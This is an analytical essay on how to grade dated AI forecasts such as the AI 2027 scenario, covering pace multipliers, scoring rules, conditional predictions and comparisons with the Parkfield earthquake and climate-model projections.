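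The score also depends on whether growth is measured on a linear or a logarithmic scale. Suppose a scenario predicts that a company's revenue will grow from $5 billion to $20 billion in a year, but it grows to only $10 billion. On a linear scale, the company has made a third of the predicted gain. On a logarithmic scale, it has made half, because revenue doubled once instead of twice. Assuming steady exponential growth, that means revenue is growing at half the predicted speed. The logarithmic scale is better for anything that grows exponentially, because it gives the same answer as comparing the predicted and actual dates on which revenue reaches $10 billion.

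Averaging the pace of different advances can hide the delay that matters most. Suppose automated coding requires two advances, both predicted to take 20 months, and one is moving at 1.5 times the predicted pace and the other at 0.5 times. The average is 1, which suggests that automated coding is on schedule. But the first advance will take about 13 months and the second 40, so automated coding will arrive 20 months late.

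Some of the measures may be irrelevant to the date. The regrading later in 2026 included public salience, on which the scenario had done worst. One critic observed that AI doesn't improve faster or slower because the public has noticed it. Kokotajlo agreed that they perhaps should have left public salience out of the calculation, which would have made their predicted dates earlier. It still belongs in a grading of the whole scenario, since the scenario made a prediction about it.

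Individual measures can also move in jumps. Investors revalue a private company mainly when it raises money or its employees sell shares, so its official valuation stays flat for months and then jumps. Within a few months of the February grading, Lifland judged that valuations had caught up and were close to the $1 trillion that the story gives for April 2026. The pace for valuation had risen from 0.44 to about 1, although the companies' overall pace had not doubled.

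The method's most basic assumption is that reality is following the scenario's sequence of events at a different speed. The third step includes a check on this, but the multiplier makes the check harder to fail. In the scenario's chapter for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government brings the country's AI companies together and prioritizes acquiring computing power. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project thought it would probably have heard by then if this had happened, and called the section "more of a miss".

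At 75% of the pace, however, the world in mid-August 2026 should have resembled the story's April. China would not have been due to centralize its AI industry until late in the year, so the prediction wasn't a miss yet. The authors were right not to use this excuse. There is no obvious reason for a government to centralize an industry later because a test score was reached later. If a grader uses the multiplier to postpone every event in the story, each missing event counts as further evidence that the world is running slowly, and almost nothing can count as a departure from the story.

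### Delay or slowdown?

If events are behind a forecast at its first checkpoint, everything could be arriving a fixed time late, such as a month, or taking a fixed percentage longer, such as 25%. One checkpoint isn't enough to tell which.

*Checking in on AI-2027* concluded in October 2025 that the scenario's predictions for August had come true in September, so reality was behind by "weeks, not months". One commenter replied that August was only about four months after the scenario was published, so the same delay amounted to a slowdown of 20% to 25%. Another commenter put the most trust in SWE-bench Verified, where scores had risen by two points a month instead of the three the scenario implied, or 33% more slowly. Because the best score had risen only 1.8 points in the last four months, this commenter thought a score of 85% might be nearly seven months away, which would make progress over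 60% slower.

| Reading of the evidence | When an event due in January 2027 arrives |
|---|---|
| One month late | February 2027 |
| Five months' time for four months' progress (pace 0.8) | June 2027 |
| Two points for every three (pace 0.67) | November 2027 |
| Over 60% slower (pace below 0.4) | After mid-2029 |

The post's author accepted that 33% slower might be right, but calculated that 21 months would therefore become 28, ending in August 2027. This mixes up two meanings of "33% slower". If everything takes 33% longer, 21 months become 28. But if progress is 33% slower, at two points a month instead of three, the same gain takes 50% longer and 21 months become 31.5. A grader can avoid the confusion by stating the actual pace as a fraction of the predicted pace and dividing the predicted time by it.

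The commenters also used higher scores than Lifland and Kokotajlo did. The post gave Claude Opus 4.1 a score of 80% in August by counting results for which the model made many attempts in parallel, whereas Lifland and Kokotajlo gave it 74.5%. Counting those results is enough to raise the gain from 2.5 points to 8, a larger difference than the one between a delay and a slowdown.

The same two hypotheses came up in the discussion of Kurzweil's predictions, over a much longer period. Someone had suggested that his predictions for 2009 were mostly correct by 2019. If so, he might be right about everything but ten years too early, or he might expect everything to happen twice as fast as it does. Because his book was published in 1999, both hypotheses fit the 2009 predictions, but they imply different dates for his later ones.

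| Kurzweil's date | Ten years late | Half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2019 | 2019 |
| 2019 | 2029 | 2039 |
| 2029 | 2039 | 2059 |

One commenter gave the constant delay a probability of 15% and the half speed 25%, leaving 60% for neither. Armstrong suggested grading the 2019 predictions again in 2029 and 2039. He also warned that many of them stay true once they come true, so the score should rise over time under almost any hypothesis. A rising score alone would therefore not support either the constant delay or the half speed. Most of the predictions would have to come true around the date that one hypothesis implies.

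When a writer builds a story one step at a time, there is a general reason to expect a slowdown rather than a delay. As another commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* explained, a step can take only a little less than its most likely time, because it can't take less than zero, but it can take much more. Suppose a story contains ten steps in sequence, and each has a 15% chance of taking one month, a 50% chance of taking two, and a 35% chance of taking six. A writer who gives each step its most likely time will finish the story in 20 months. The expected time is 32.5 months, which is about 0.62 times the story's pace.

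This is close to 65%, so a pace well below 1 doesn't necessarily show that the writer misjudged any of the steps. Lifland replied that the team mostly hadn't calculated the most likely outcome of each step, and had set the overall date by the year in which a superhuman coder seemed most likely. The argument therefore applies only partly to *AI 2027*, but it applies fully to Kokotajlo's 2021 story, which he wrote one year at a time.

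### The regrading later in 2026

In spring 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used the figure of 65% to predict an automated coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers, in 2028. By August the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. It gave its formula for the new date, in years:

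(2027 − 2025.25) / 0.75 + 2025.25 = 2027.6

The 1.75 years in the brackets are the 21 months from publication to January 2027. At a pace of 0.75, the formula gives the end of July 2027. A pace of 0.9 gives March 2027, 0.7 gives October, and 0.6 gives early 2028. The target date matters almost as much as the pace. In the story, the superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone, arrives in March 2027. Using that date instead of January moves the result at a pace of 0.75 from July to October. Kokotajlo gave the result little weight and moved his own forecast only one month earlier because of it.

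Part of the rise from 65% came from changes in the list of predictions. Dropping the poor benchmark results for mid-2025 would have raised the estimate, but the team also dropped the late-2025 predictions about computing power, most of which had been on pace, and this probably lowered it. The team left out the leading Chinese company's computing budget because it had too little data. It also made separate estimates of research speedup for public AI and for AI that companies keep internal, where it had previously compared a single estimate with the scenario's figures for both.

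Dropping old predictions gives only a rough estimate of the current speed, because an average since publication responds slowly to recent events. A grader who trusts the averages at two dates can calculate the speed between them. At the end of 2025, nine months after publication, the world was 5.9 months into the story, at an average pace of 0.65. By mid-August 2026, after 16.5 months, it was 13.2 months in, at an average pace of 0.8. It had covered 7.3 months of the story in 7.5 months, which is almost exactly the predicted speed. Using the ends of the August range instead of 0.8 gives speeds from 0.76 to 1.2. The two lists of predictions differ, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a forecast can be behind schedule without falling further behind.

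### Early arrivals

A reader who relies on a scenario's dates can lose as much from an event that comes early as from one that comes late. The reader who tracked 53 claims from the scenario found that most of its predictions about capabilities were running late, while several about security and government were early. The clearest early case was Claude Mythos Preview's discovery of thousands of software flaws. The same reader matched this with Agent-2, a fictional model of early 2027, and called it about a year early. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, but according to the AI Futures Project it had deployed the model internally on 24 February. The February date is the better comparison because OpenBrain also keeps Agent-2 to itself. This point came after less than 11 months in reality and 21 months in the story, so progress was nearly twice the scenario's pace.

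Someone who had planned to have their software secure by January 2027 would have been unprepared when the event came in 2026. Grading against a strict deadline doesn't penalize this error, since anything that happens in 2026 has happened by 2027. Penalizing only lateness also lets forecasters do well easily by putting everything far in the future.

The same event can count as late if the grader matches it with a different passage. Mythos Preview came a few months late if the match is Agent-1, whose training makes it "a good hacker" in late 2025. "Early" is probably the fairer mark, though, because Agent-2 is a better match for a system that finds thousands of unknown flaws. Agent-2 is more skilled than Agent-1, coming close to the best human hackers, and can run as thousands of copies.

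Kokotajlo's 2021 story contains a larger error in the same direction. In it, AIs reach the level of human experts at Diplomacy in 2025. In November 2022, Meta announced Cicero, which ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league. If that counts as expert level, it happened 15 months after the story was published, instead of at least 41. A grader who called the prediction an impressive hit because it came true "by 2025" would be rewarding a forecast that was more than two years too slow.

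In recent AI forecasting, predicted events also seem to have come early more often than late. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated it most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. By Todd's rule of thumb, what they expected in six months took six to 18 months, a pace of 0.33 to 1. On that scale, the 65% for *AI 2027* is a typical error for an optimistic forecaster, and most other forecasters would score above 1.

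The scenario's weakest measure, AI's acceleration of its own development, changed direction in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues concluded that it was five months ahead of the scenario, based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. One way to calculate that figure is 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74.

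An event that happens in the nineteenth month after publication instead of the twenty-fourth is five months early, which is a pace of 24/19, or 1.26. As recently as August, research speedup had been well behind the other measures of pace. One of the two calculations covers software research across leading companies, and the other covers overall progress at Anthropic. But both concern how much AI is speeding up AI, and adjusting the scenario's timeline by one would have given a very different date from adjusting it by the other.

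The new figure is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3, which by the same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.4 for AI's part. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't narrow the range. A grader should report the range as well as the five months.

### Scoring a whole distribution

The methods so far compare one date with another. If a forecaster gives a probability for every possible date, a grader can score them all at once without choosing a window or a starting point. F(T) is the probability the forecaster gave to the event happening by date T. For each month, the grader squares the difference between F(T) and the outcome by then, which is 0 before the event and 1 afterward, and then adds up the squares. This is the Brier score applied to every possible deadline. Statisticians call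 it the continuous ranked probability score, and lower is better.

If a forecaster is certain of a single date, the total is the number of months by which that date was wrong, early or late. Suppose an event happens in January 2029. Someone who was sure of January 2027 scores 24. Someone who gave equal chances to January 2027 and January 2031 has a squared gap of 0.25 in each of 48 months, and scores 12. The second forecaster's lower score is better, even though both of their dates were two years off, because they were not sure of either.

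Many of the events in a scenario haven't happened yet, and a grader who waits for them all may wait for decades. The log score can handle these. If the event has not happened by date T, the forecaster gets

ln(1 − F(T))

If the event has not happened by time T, the forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to it not happening by then. This is the ordinary log score for the question "will it happen by T?" when the answer is no. If the event has happened, the score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the month in which it happened.

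The short forecast is one version of the AI Futures Project's model from August 2026. According to a reader who quoted it, it gave an automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by November 2026, 50% by October 2027, and 90% by May 2031. The long forecast is an invented rival that gives 2%, 10% and 45% for the same dates. The single-month probabilities in the last row, 4% and 1%, are also invented.

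| What happens | Short forecast | Long forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing by the end of November 2026 | ln 0.90 = −0.11 | ln 0.98 = −0.02 |
| Nothing by the end of October 2027 | ln 0.50 = −0.69 | ln 0.90 = −0.11 |
| Nothing by the end of May 2031 | ln 0.10 = −2.30 | ln 0.55 = −0.60 |
| It arrives in October 2027 | ln 0.04 = −3.22 | ln 0.01 = −4.61 |

Until the event happens, the longer forecast is always ahead, and a forecast of "never" has a perfect score. The shorter forecast can take the lead only when the event happens, so an interim score is a poor basis for declaring a winner. The size of the gap is still informative. A gap of 0.09 after November 2026 would hardly matter, because the short forecaster had also said that the coder would probably not have arrived by then, but a gap of 1.7 in 2031 would be serious. The grader should set the dates for these checks in advance, because someone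 who can choose when to stop can stop while their favorite is ahead.

### Parkfield

Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck near Parkfield, a small town on California's San Andreas Fault, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, or about once every 22 years. In 1985, William Bakun and Allan Lindh of the US Geological Survey predicted that the next would come around 1988, with a 95% chance that it would arrive before 1993. Scientists covered the area with instruments, but the earthquake did not come until September 2004.

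The earthquake had about the predicted magnitude and broke the predicted stretch of fault, although the break began at the opposite end from the one predicted. A grader who ignored dates would mark most of the forecast right, but it would be a miss under a strict deadline or any reasonable window.

The pace multiplier depends on the starting date. If we count from the previous earthquake in 1966, the forecasters expected a wait of 21.5 years and the actual wait was about 38, for a pace of 0.56. If we count from the forecast's publication in 1985, as the graders of *AI 2027* do with its predictions, the expected wait was 2.4 years and the actual wait was 19, for a pace of 0.12. Neither number helps much in predicting the next earthquake, because the forecast missed by underestimating how much the gaps between earthquakes vary, not by overestimating the speed of a steady process.

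The log score shows this better, and a grader could have used it in January 1993, when the earthquake had not happened. Bakun and Lindh had given that outcome a 5% chance, so they scored ln 0.05, or −3.0. Someone who assumed that earthquakes happen at random, once every 22 years on average, would have given it about 71% and scored −0.34.

The window was narrow partly because Bakun and Lindh treated the 1934 earthquake, which struck about ten years ahead of the regular pattern, as an exception when they calculated the date of the next one. A bell curve fitted to all five gaps between earthquakes, including the short one before 1934 and the long one after it, would have given about a 40% chance of no earthquake before 1993, for a score of −0.92.

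## How is a prediction graded when its condition was not met?

Governments and companies can postpone an AI system, unlike the Parkfield earthquake. Suppose a government orders a pause in early 2027 and no automated coder has arrived by the end of the year. A forecaster who expected one by then may reply that the forecast assumed no pause. Whether a grader should accept this depends mostly on when the forecaster wrote the assumption down.

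### Where to look for conditions

Some predictions state their conditions. *AI 2027* forecasts how quickly AI will go from a superhuman coder (SC) to superintelligence "conditional on SC being achieved in March 2027". Read strictly, this forecast doesn't apply if the coder arrives in April. A sensible grader would still use it then, because the reasoning doesn't depend on the exact month, but would hesitate if the coder arrived in 2032, when there would be far more computing power.

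Other conditions come from branches in the story. The race ending assumes that a committee votes to keep going, and the slowdown ending assumes that it votes to slow down, so at least one ending's condition will not be met. The slowdown ending also assumes that the slowdown works. Lifland said on AXRP that the team wanted to show what the future looks like "if we condition on success". They had tried to write a slowdown that would still work if two or three months weren't enough to make the AI safe, but couldn't find plausible geopolitics for it. The ending doesn't predict that slowdowns usually work, so it wouldn't be contradicted if a real company slowed down and lost control of its AI anyway.

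Silent conditions don't appear in the story. One example is the assumption in Lifland and Jurkovic's supplement that there will be no catastrophe, slowdown or supply disruption. The supplement also gives an "all-things-considered" forecast that adjusts for influences such as geopolitics. The adjustment moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder from 2028, in the more detailed of the two models, to 2030. A government slowdown is a geopolitical influence, so it's unclear whether a slowdown would void the 2030 forecast or the forecast already allows for it.

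### Why a failed condition voids a prediction

In formal logic, "if A then B" counts as true whenever A is false. If no theft took place, a grader who used this rule would have to mark both "if China steals Agent-1, its research will speed up" and "if China steals Agent-1, its research will slow down" as correct. A forecaster could build a perfect record by making only predictions whose conditions will not be met.

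The rule also rewards dishonest probabilities. Suppose a forecaster thinks A has a 30% chance of happening, and B has an 80% chance if A happens. If a failed condition counts as a hit, the prediction has a 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 94% chance of being marked true, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by stating 94%. If a failed condition counts as a miss, the best answer is 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%. The honest answer of 80% gets the best expected score only if the grader ignores the prediction when A doesn't happen.

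Forecasting platforms void a conditional question when its condition is not met. Metaculus annuls the question, and Manifold lets the question's creator cancel it and return the traders' play money.

Voiding has a cost, because a forecaster who attaches unlikely conditions to everything will almost never get a score. The remedy is to ask for the probability of the condition as well. The log score then splits into two parts:

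ln P(A and B) = ln P(A) + ln P(B given A)

| What happens | Score for A | Score for B given A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | ln 0.3 = −1.20 | ln 0.8 = −0.22 | −1.43 |
| A without B | ln 0.3 = −1.20 | ln 0.2 = −1.61 | −2.81 |
| No A | ln 0.7 = −0.36 | Void | −0.36 |

If both events happen, most of the penalty is for doubting A, and the forecaster was right about what A would lead to. If A doesn't happen, the forecaster gets −0.36 whether they gave B an 80% or 8% probability.

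The same rule applies to a whole story, in which each chapter assumes the ones before it, but a grader should void only the claims that depend on an event that didn't happen. Most claims depend on only a few earlier events, so it would be far too strict to void everything from 2023 onward in Kokotajlo's 2021 story because of one wrong event in the 2022 chapter. In the August 2027 chapter of *AI 2027*, for example, DeepCent, China's leading AI company, has built on the stolen Agent-2 and is two months behind OpenBrain. If the theft doesn't happen, a grader should mark it as a miss and void the claim about the two-month gap. The same chapter's claim that China has 10% of the world's AI computing power doesn't depend on the theft, so it still counts.

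A story rarely gives the probability of its conditions, but its authors may have hinted at it elsewhere. For example, the AI 2027 website's page about the team's tabletop exercises calls major government intervention "unlikely" before someone builds an automated research engineer. A reader who takes "unlikely" to mean 20% would score this forecast −0.22 if no intervention comes first and −1.61 if one does.

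### Conditions named after a miss

Almost any two-year period includes an unexpected event, such as a new export rule, a lawsuit or a shortage. A forecaster who can name conditions afterward will therefore almost always find one that failed, and has a reason to look only when a prediction was wrong. A condition added afterward removes the miss from the forecaster's record, whereas the experts Tetlock studied who said they were almost right still had the miss on theirs.

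Suppose six of a forecaster's ten predictions come true, and the forecaster blames a chip shortage for three of the four misses. Voiding those three raises the hit rate from 60% to 86%. A grader can check whether the forecaster is excusing only misses by applying the same condition to the hits. If the shortage also affected four of the six successful predictions, voiding those as well leaves two hits out of three predictions, or 67%.

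When a prediction's condition fails partway through, the grader should still score the period before the failure, even if the condition was stated in advance. In the August 2026 forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo gave an automated coder a 50% chance of arriving by November 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Suppose none had arrived by the end of April 2030 and governments then imposed a pause. Voiding the whole forecast would hide a serious miss. The grader should score it up to the pause at ln 0.10 = −2.30, since Kokotajlo left a 10% chance of no arrival by then, and void only the later dates.

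This can be a little harsh, because governments may be most likely to order a pause when an automated coder seems close, in which case the pause prevents the forecast from coming true just before it otherwise would have. But the alternative would excuse years of error because of a late intervention.

### The "technically feasible" clarification

In the same August update, the AI Futures Project clarified that its forecasts are conditional on AI progress going as fast as is technically feasible, and admitted that it hadn't been clear about this before. Its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, such as government intervention, but the authors hadn't thought much about such slowdowns, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none.

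The team made the change more than a year before Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder, and no pause had occurred that would void a prediction, so it was not an excuse for a miss. The team argued that a conditional forecast is more informative than one that tries to account for the likelihood of various levels of slowdown. This is reasonable for some readers. A government deciding whether to slow AI down wants to know what will happen if it doesn't, and an unconditional forecast already includes a guess about its decision. But someone choosing a career wants to know when the coder will actually arrive, so they also need to know the chance of a slowdown.

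The clarification makes the older forecasts harder to compare. Suppose an author thinks an automated coder has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, and that there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that would rule it out. The unconditional probability is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. An author who switches from the unconditional forecast to the conditional one will seem to have become more confident without changing their mind. Two authors with the same beliefs could also appear to disagree by ten percentage points if they report different kinds of forecast.

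If a slowdown happens and there is no coder by the deadline, the author who said 40% gets a score of ln 0.6 = −0.51, while the author who said 50% gets no score. A grader therefore needs to know whether each forecast assumed no slowdown. For older forecasts, the fairest approach is to grade by what readers could see at the time. If the materials implied an allowance for slowdowns, a slowdown shouldn't void the forecast, even if one of the authors privately assumed there wouldn't be one. The April 2025 supplement is different because its condition was published from the start. The team has since edited its supplementary materials to match the new policy, so graders should work from archived copies.

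The newer forecasts have a different problem, which is that AI progress never goes quite as fast as is technically feasible. Companies spend time on safety tests, wait for permits to build power plants, and run short of money. Read strictly, the condition has already failed, and every miss would be void. In Lifland and colleagues' November 2026 update, the wording was "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", which is easier to apply. The three versions treat the same events differently:

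| Event before the deadline | April 2025 supplement | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments enforce a long pause | Void | Void | Void |
| A war cuts off the supply of chips | Void | Unclear | Scored |
| Investors stop paying for larger data centers | Scored | Unclear | Scored |
| One company delays a model for a month of safety tests | Unclear | Unclear | Scored |

The November version still leaves a grader to decide what "substantial" means. The forecasters could settle this by naming a threshold, such as a pause of at least three months at the leading company.

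### Correcting for the wrong inputs

A forecast can also be wrong about its inputs but right about what those inputs would do. Climate scientists have a way to check for this in projections of global warming, which depend on how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases and how much of them people will emit. A scientist who understands the physics perfectly can still predict the wrong temperature by misjudging future emissions.

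Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, graded 17 projections of global temperature dating back to 1970. They first compared the predicted and actual warming over time. They then divided the warming by the change in forcing, the push that greenhouse gases and other outside influences give to the climate. This ratio shows how much warming each model projected for a given amount of forcing, regardless of the emissions assumed.

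The researchers called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them included zero. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent before the correction, and 14 were afterward.

The the middle scenario that James Hansen and his colleagues published in 1988 is one of the best-known climate projections. It overestimated subsequent warming by about 54%, but its forcing also grew 27% faster than the best estimate of actual forcing. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model overestimated warming per unit of forcing by about 21%. That is within the margin of error, so adjusting for forcing changes the result from inconsistent with observations to consistent.

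The correction could also hurt a projection. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection had predicted the temperature very well, but only because it overestimated the climate's sensitivity and underestimated the forcing, and the two errors canceled out. After the correction, it became one of the three inconsistent projections. The method is more trustworthy than an excuse because it can lower a grade as well as raise it.

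The rise from 10 to 14 consistent projections makes the models look a little better than they were, though. Hausfather and colleagues also calculated a skill score, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no warming. The average was 0.69 both before and after the correction. Scientists don't know the real forcing exactly, so dividing by it adds uncertainty, and a wider margin of error makes it easier to call a projection consistent. Syukuro Manabe's 1970 projection remained consistent even though its skill fell from 0.84 to 0.51.

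The method also breaks down when the assumed inputs differ greatly from the real ones. Hansen's low-emissions scenario used the same model, with the same physics, as the middle one but assumed that forcing would stop growing after 2000. After the correction, it was inconsistent with observations. Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?*, explained that the correction works badly for scenarios in which forcing doesn't grow nearly linearly.

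In the comments on Schmidt's post, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. defended a simpler method. He agreed that nobody should blame Hansen for failing to predict emissions, but thought a grader should pick the published scenario closest to reality and compare its temperatures with the real ones. By that test, he said, the 1988 forecast predicted too much warming. Another commenter compared this to a doctor who estimates the risk of cancer from smoking one or two packs a day. If the patient smokes one and a half, neither estimate will match, but the doctor wasn't wrong. The analogy supports the correction, as long as the doctor wrote down the number of packs. The climate modelers had recorded their assumptions, because Hausfather and colleagues included only projections published with figures for future carbon dioxide.

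### Could graders do this for AI scenarios?

*AI 2027* also published many of its inputs. For example, OpenBrain has computing costs of $40 billion in 2026 and uses 25% of its computing power for experiments in June 2027. A grader could replace such figures with real ones and check whether AI improved as much as the scenario's reasoning would then imply.

This probably wouldn't have helped the scenario for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded computing power as mostly on pace, so a shortage of it doesn't explain the slower overall progress. There is some room for doubt because they were uncertain about the largest training run.

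If computing power had fallen short, the grader would need to know how much progress computing power produces, and AI researchers have no accepted equation for this. *AI 2027* attributes about half of current progress to computing power and half to better algorithms. Suppose the story predicts 12 units of progress in a year, six from each source, but computing power contributes only three. The grader now expects nine units, and if nine occurred, the corrected pace is 1, exactly on schedule. But researchers also need computing power to test new algorithms. If the shortage halves the algorithms' contribution too, the grader expects only six units, and the same nine units give a corrected pace of 1.5, far ahead of schedule.

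Forecasters disagree about this link. Lifland and colleagues thought that AI caused most of the acceleration METR had estimated at Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that computing power for experiments was a likely cause. A grader who corrected for the link would first need to settle this disagreement.

Investment is harder to correct for than emissions because it depends on AI progress, which is what the scenario predicts. A warm decade does little to increase emissions, but a better AI model brings in revenue and attracts money for the next one. If investment falls short because customers found AI disappointing, replacing the predicted investment with the real figure would excuse an error in the scenario's prediction of AI progress.

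The most promising approach may be to rerun the forecasters' own model. Lifland and Jurkovic published their code, and the May 2025 version includes a schedule for the growth of computing power. Someone could replace that schedule with the actual growth, keep everything else the same, and see what date the model would have produced for a superhuman coder. However, companies keep some of the necessary figures secret, and the result wouldn't help grade the predictions about the protests or the Chinese spies.

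### When a warning changes the outcome

Some forecasters don't want the conditions of their predictions to be met. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues predicted that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would likely arrive in 2027 if there was no substantial deliberate slowdown. In the same post, they called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments and companies follow this advice, the forecast will be void, neither right nor wrong.

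Forecasters who say their warning prevented the event are claiming that the event was coming, that the slowdown stopped it, and that the warning helped cause the slowdown. A void forecast supports none of these claims.

The forecaster's own probabilities limit how strongly they can claim that a pause prevented the predicted event. Kokotajlo's August forecast gave an automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027 and a 50% chance by November. If a pause began at the end of January and no coder had arrived, his forecast would imply a 0.40 / 0.90 = 44% chance that one would have arrived by November without the pause. He could say that the pause may well have prevented this, but by his own numbers it would be slightly more likely that no coder would have arrived by then anyway.

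Better evidence could come from places where nobody slowed down. If American companies paused and a Chinese company with similar resources built an automated coder on schedule, the American forecast would look much more credible. Records from before the pause would also help, especially if they showed AI reaching the forecast's intermediate milestones on time. To show that the warning influenced the decision to pause, the forecaster would need minutes or testimony from the people who made it, and their plans from before they heard the warning.

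Hansen's 1988 projection shows why that last step matters. Much of the excess forcing in his middle scenario came from methane and halocarbons, a group of gases that includes the CFCs once common in refrigerators. One commenter on Schmidt's post attributed the shortfall partly to the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, and partly to the collapse of the Soviet Union, which helped limit methane. So a policy did prevent some of the predicted warming, but governments had signed the protocol to protect the ozone layer, and they did so in 1987, before Hansen published his projection.

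A similar question may soon come up for *AI 2027*, in which China steals Agent-2 in February 2027. If no theft happens, the authors could say that their story persuaded companies to improve their security. But in the story, the spies succeed even though OpenBrain has already reached SL3, a level of security meant to stop criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project thought that Anthropic and OpenAI probably hadn't reached SL3, although protection of the model weights alone might be better. Unless security has improved a great deal since then, the lack of a theft in February would more likely mean that the authors had misjudged China's intentions or abilities.

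## Should graders score the story or the authors' stated probabilities?

From the first day, the front page of *AI 2027* had a footnote in which its authors wrote that their medians for AGI were somewhat later than 2027, meaning they thought AGI would more likely arrive after that year. If 2027 ends without superhuman AI, a grader who scores the story will call the date a miss, while one who scores the authors' probabilities will give them a fairly good mark.

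### How 2027 got into the title

Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was 2027 when his team started its first draft in January 2024, and it was still 2027 when they finished a full draft that December. In February 2025, two months before publication, he moved it to 2028, mostly because of the model that Lifland and Jurkovic were developing. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post from January 2026, gives the medians at publication as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland.

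Kokotajlo still considered the story's year the most likely one, and Lifland said on AXRP that basically everyone on the team saw it as one of the most likely. AGI forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold had a similar shape at the time, with a peak around the end of 2027 and a median in 2031.

Kokotajlo considered moving the story back a year, but decided this would take a long time and change none of its implications. He said the team would have rewritten it if the model had made 2027 look implausible. One of his co-authors thought a story could use any date between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast, as long as the authors were open about it.

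The title was a separate decision. For a while Kokotajlo argued for "What Superintelligence Looks Like", but his colleagues convinced him that the title should be short and include the year. One reader thought this choice sacrificed credibility the team would need in 2027. Another pointed out that only about seven paragraphs of the scenario describe superintelligence, so Kokotajlo's alternative would have fit the text poorly.

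A third reader doubted the year would matter much, arguing that if AI is obviously transforming the world by the end of 2027, few people will care that the title was slightly early, and if AI still looks like a normal technology, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped. That may be true of the authors' reputations, but a grader still has to give the date a numerical score.

Others disagreed about the purpose of the date. One critic wanted a more cautious year so the scenario would stay relevant longer. Someone replied that it can be just as prudent to warn people about a danger that may come sooner than they expect, even if the chance is below 50%. This is a good defense of writing about 2027. People prepare for floods that probably won't happen this year, and we don't count those preparations as failed forecasts if no flood comes. But the authors called the scenario their "best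 guess" and said their goal was predictive accuracy, so they can't ask a grader to treat it only as a warning.

### Comparing an old mode with a new median

In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario. He added that his team's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now a bit longer still, at around 2030. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* quoted the first remark but paraphrased the second as saying that 2027 had been "only a central estimate". A central estimate is usually a median, and Kokotajlo had written that his team's estimates were later than 2027. The article also gave a new date for superintelligence of around 2034, so a reader would conclude that the forecasters had moved their central estimate by about seven years.

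The AI Futures Project said several newspapers and magazines had made similar errors. It said the Guardian, the Daily Mirror and Inc implied that the team had been confident of 2027, while the Guardian, the Mirror, the Independent and the Washington Post compared the old mode with a new model's output at its median settings. According to the project, the same four also treated the forecast on its website as Kokotajlo's, although it used Lifland's settings.

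We can estimate how much these mistakes exaggerate a change of mind using the medians the project gave in January 2026. It treats a year without a month as the middle of that year.

| Comparison | From | To | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's old median with his new one | Mid-2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years |
| The story's year with Kokotajlo's new median | Mid-2027 | December 2030 | 3.5 years |
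| Lifland's old median with his new one | Mid-2031 | January 2035 | 3.5 years |
| The story's year with Lifland's new median | Mid-2027 | January 2035 | 7.5 years |

In the last comparison, four of the 7.5 years come from switching between two people and two kinds of estimate, and only 3.5 come from Lifland changing his mind. (Both men moved their dates for an automated coder earlier again in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.)

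The project conceded that the comparison was "tricky", because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It had added a paragraph about modes and medians to the scenario's front page in November 2025, more than seven months after publication. When graders decide what the authors told readers in April, they should ignore that paragraph but count the original footnote and the subtitle of the launch announcement in Astral Codex Ten, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

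One passage of *AI 2027* probably added to the confusion. It describes AIs going from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything "over the course of 2027", and calls this "roughly our median guess". The authors seem to have meant that the change would take about a year, because they added that it could happen up to five times slower or faster. But a reader could easily take 2027 to be the median date.

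### The case for scoring the probabilities

A median in 2028 implies that Kokotajlo put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 below 50%. Suppose he put it at 40%.

| | AGI arrives by the end of 2027 | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score at 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Brier score if the story counts as a certainty | 0 | 1 |

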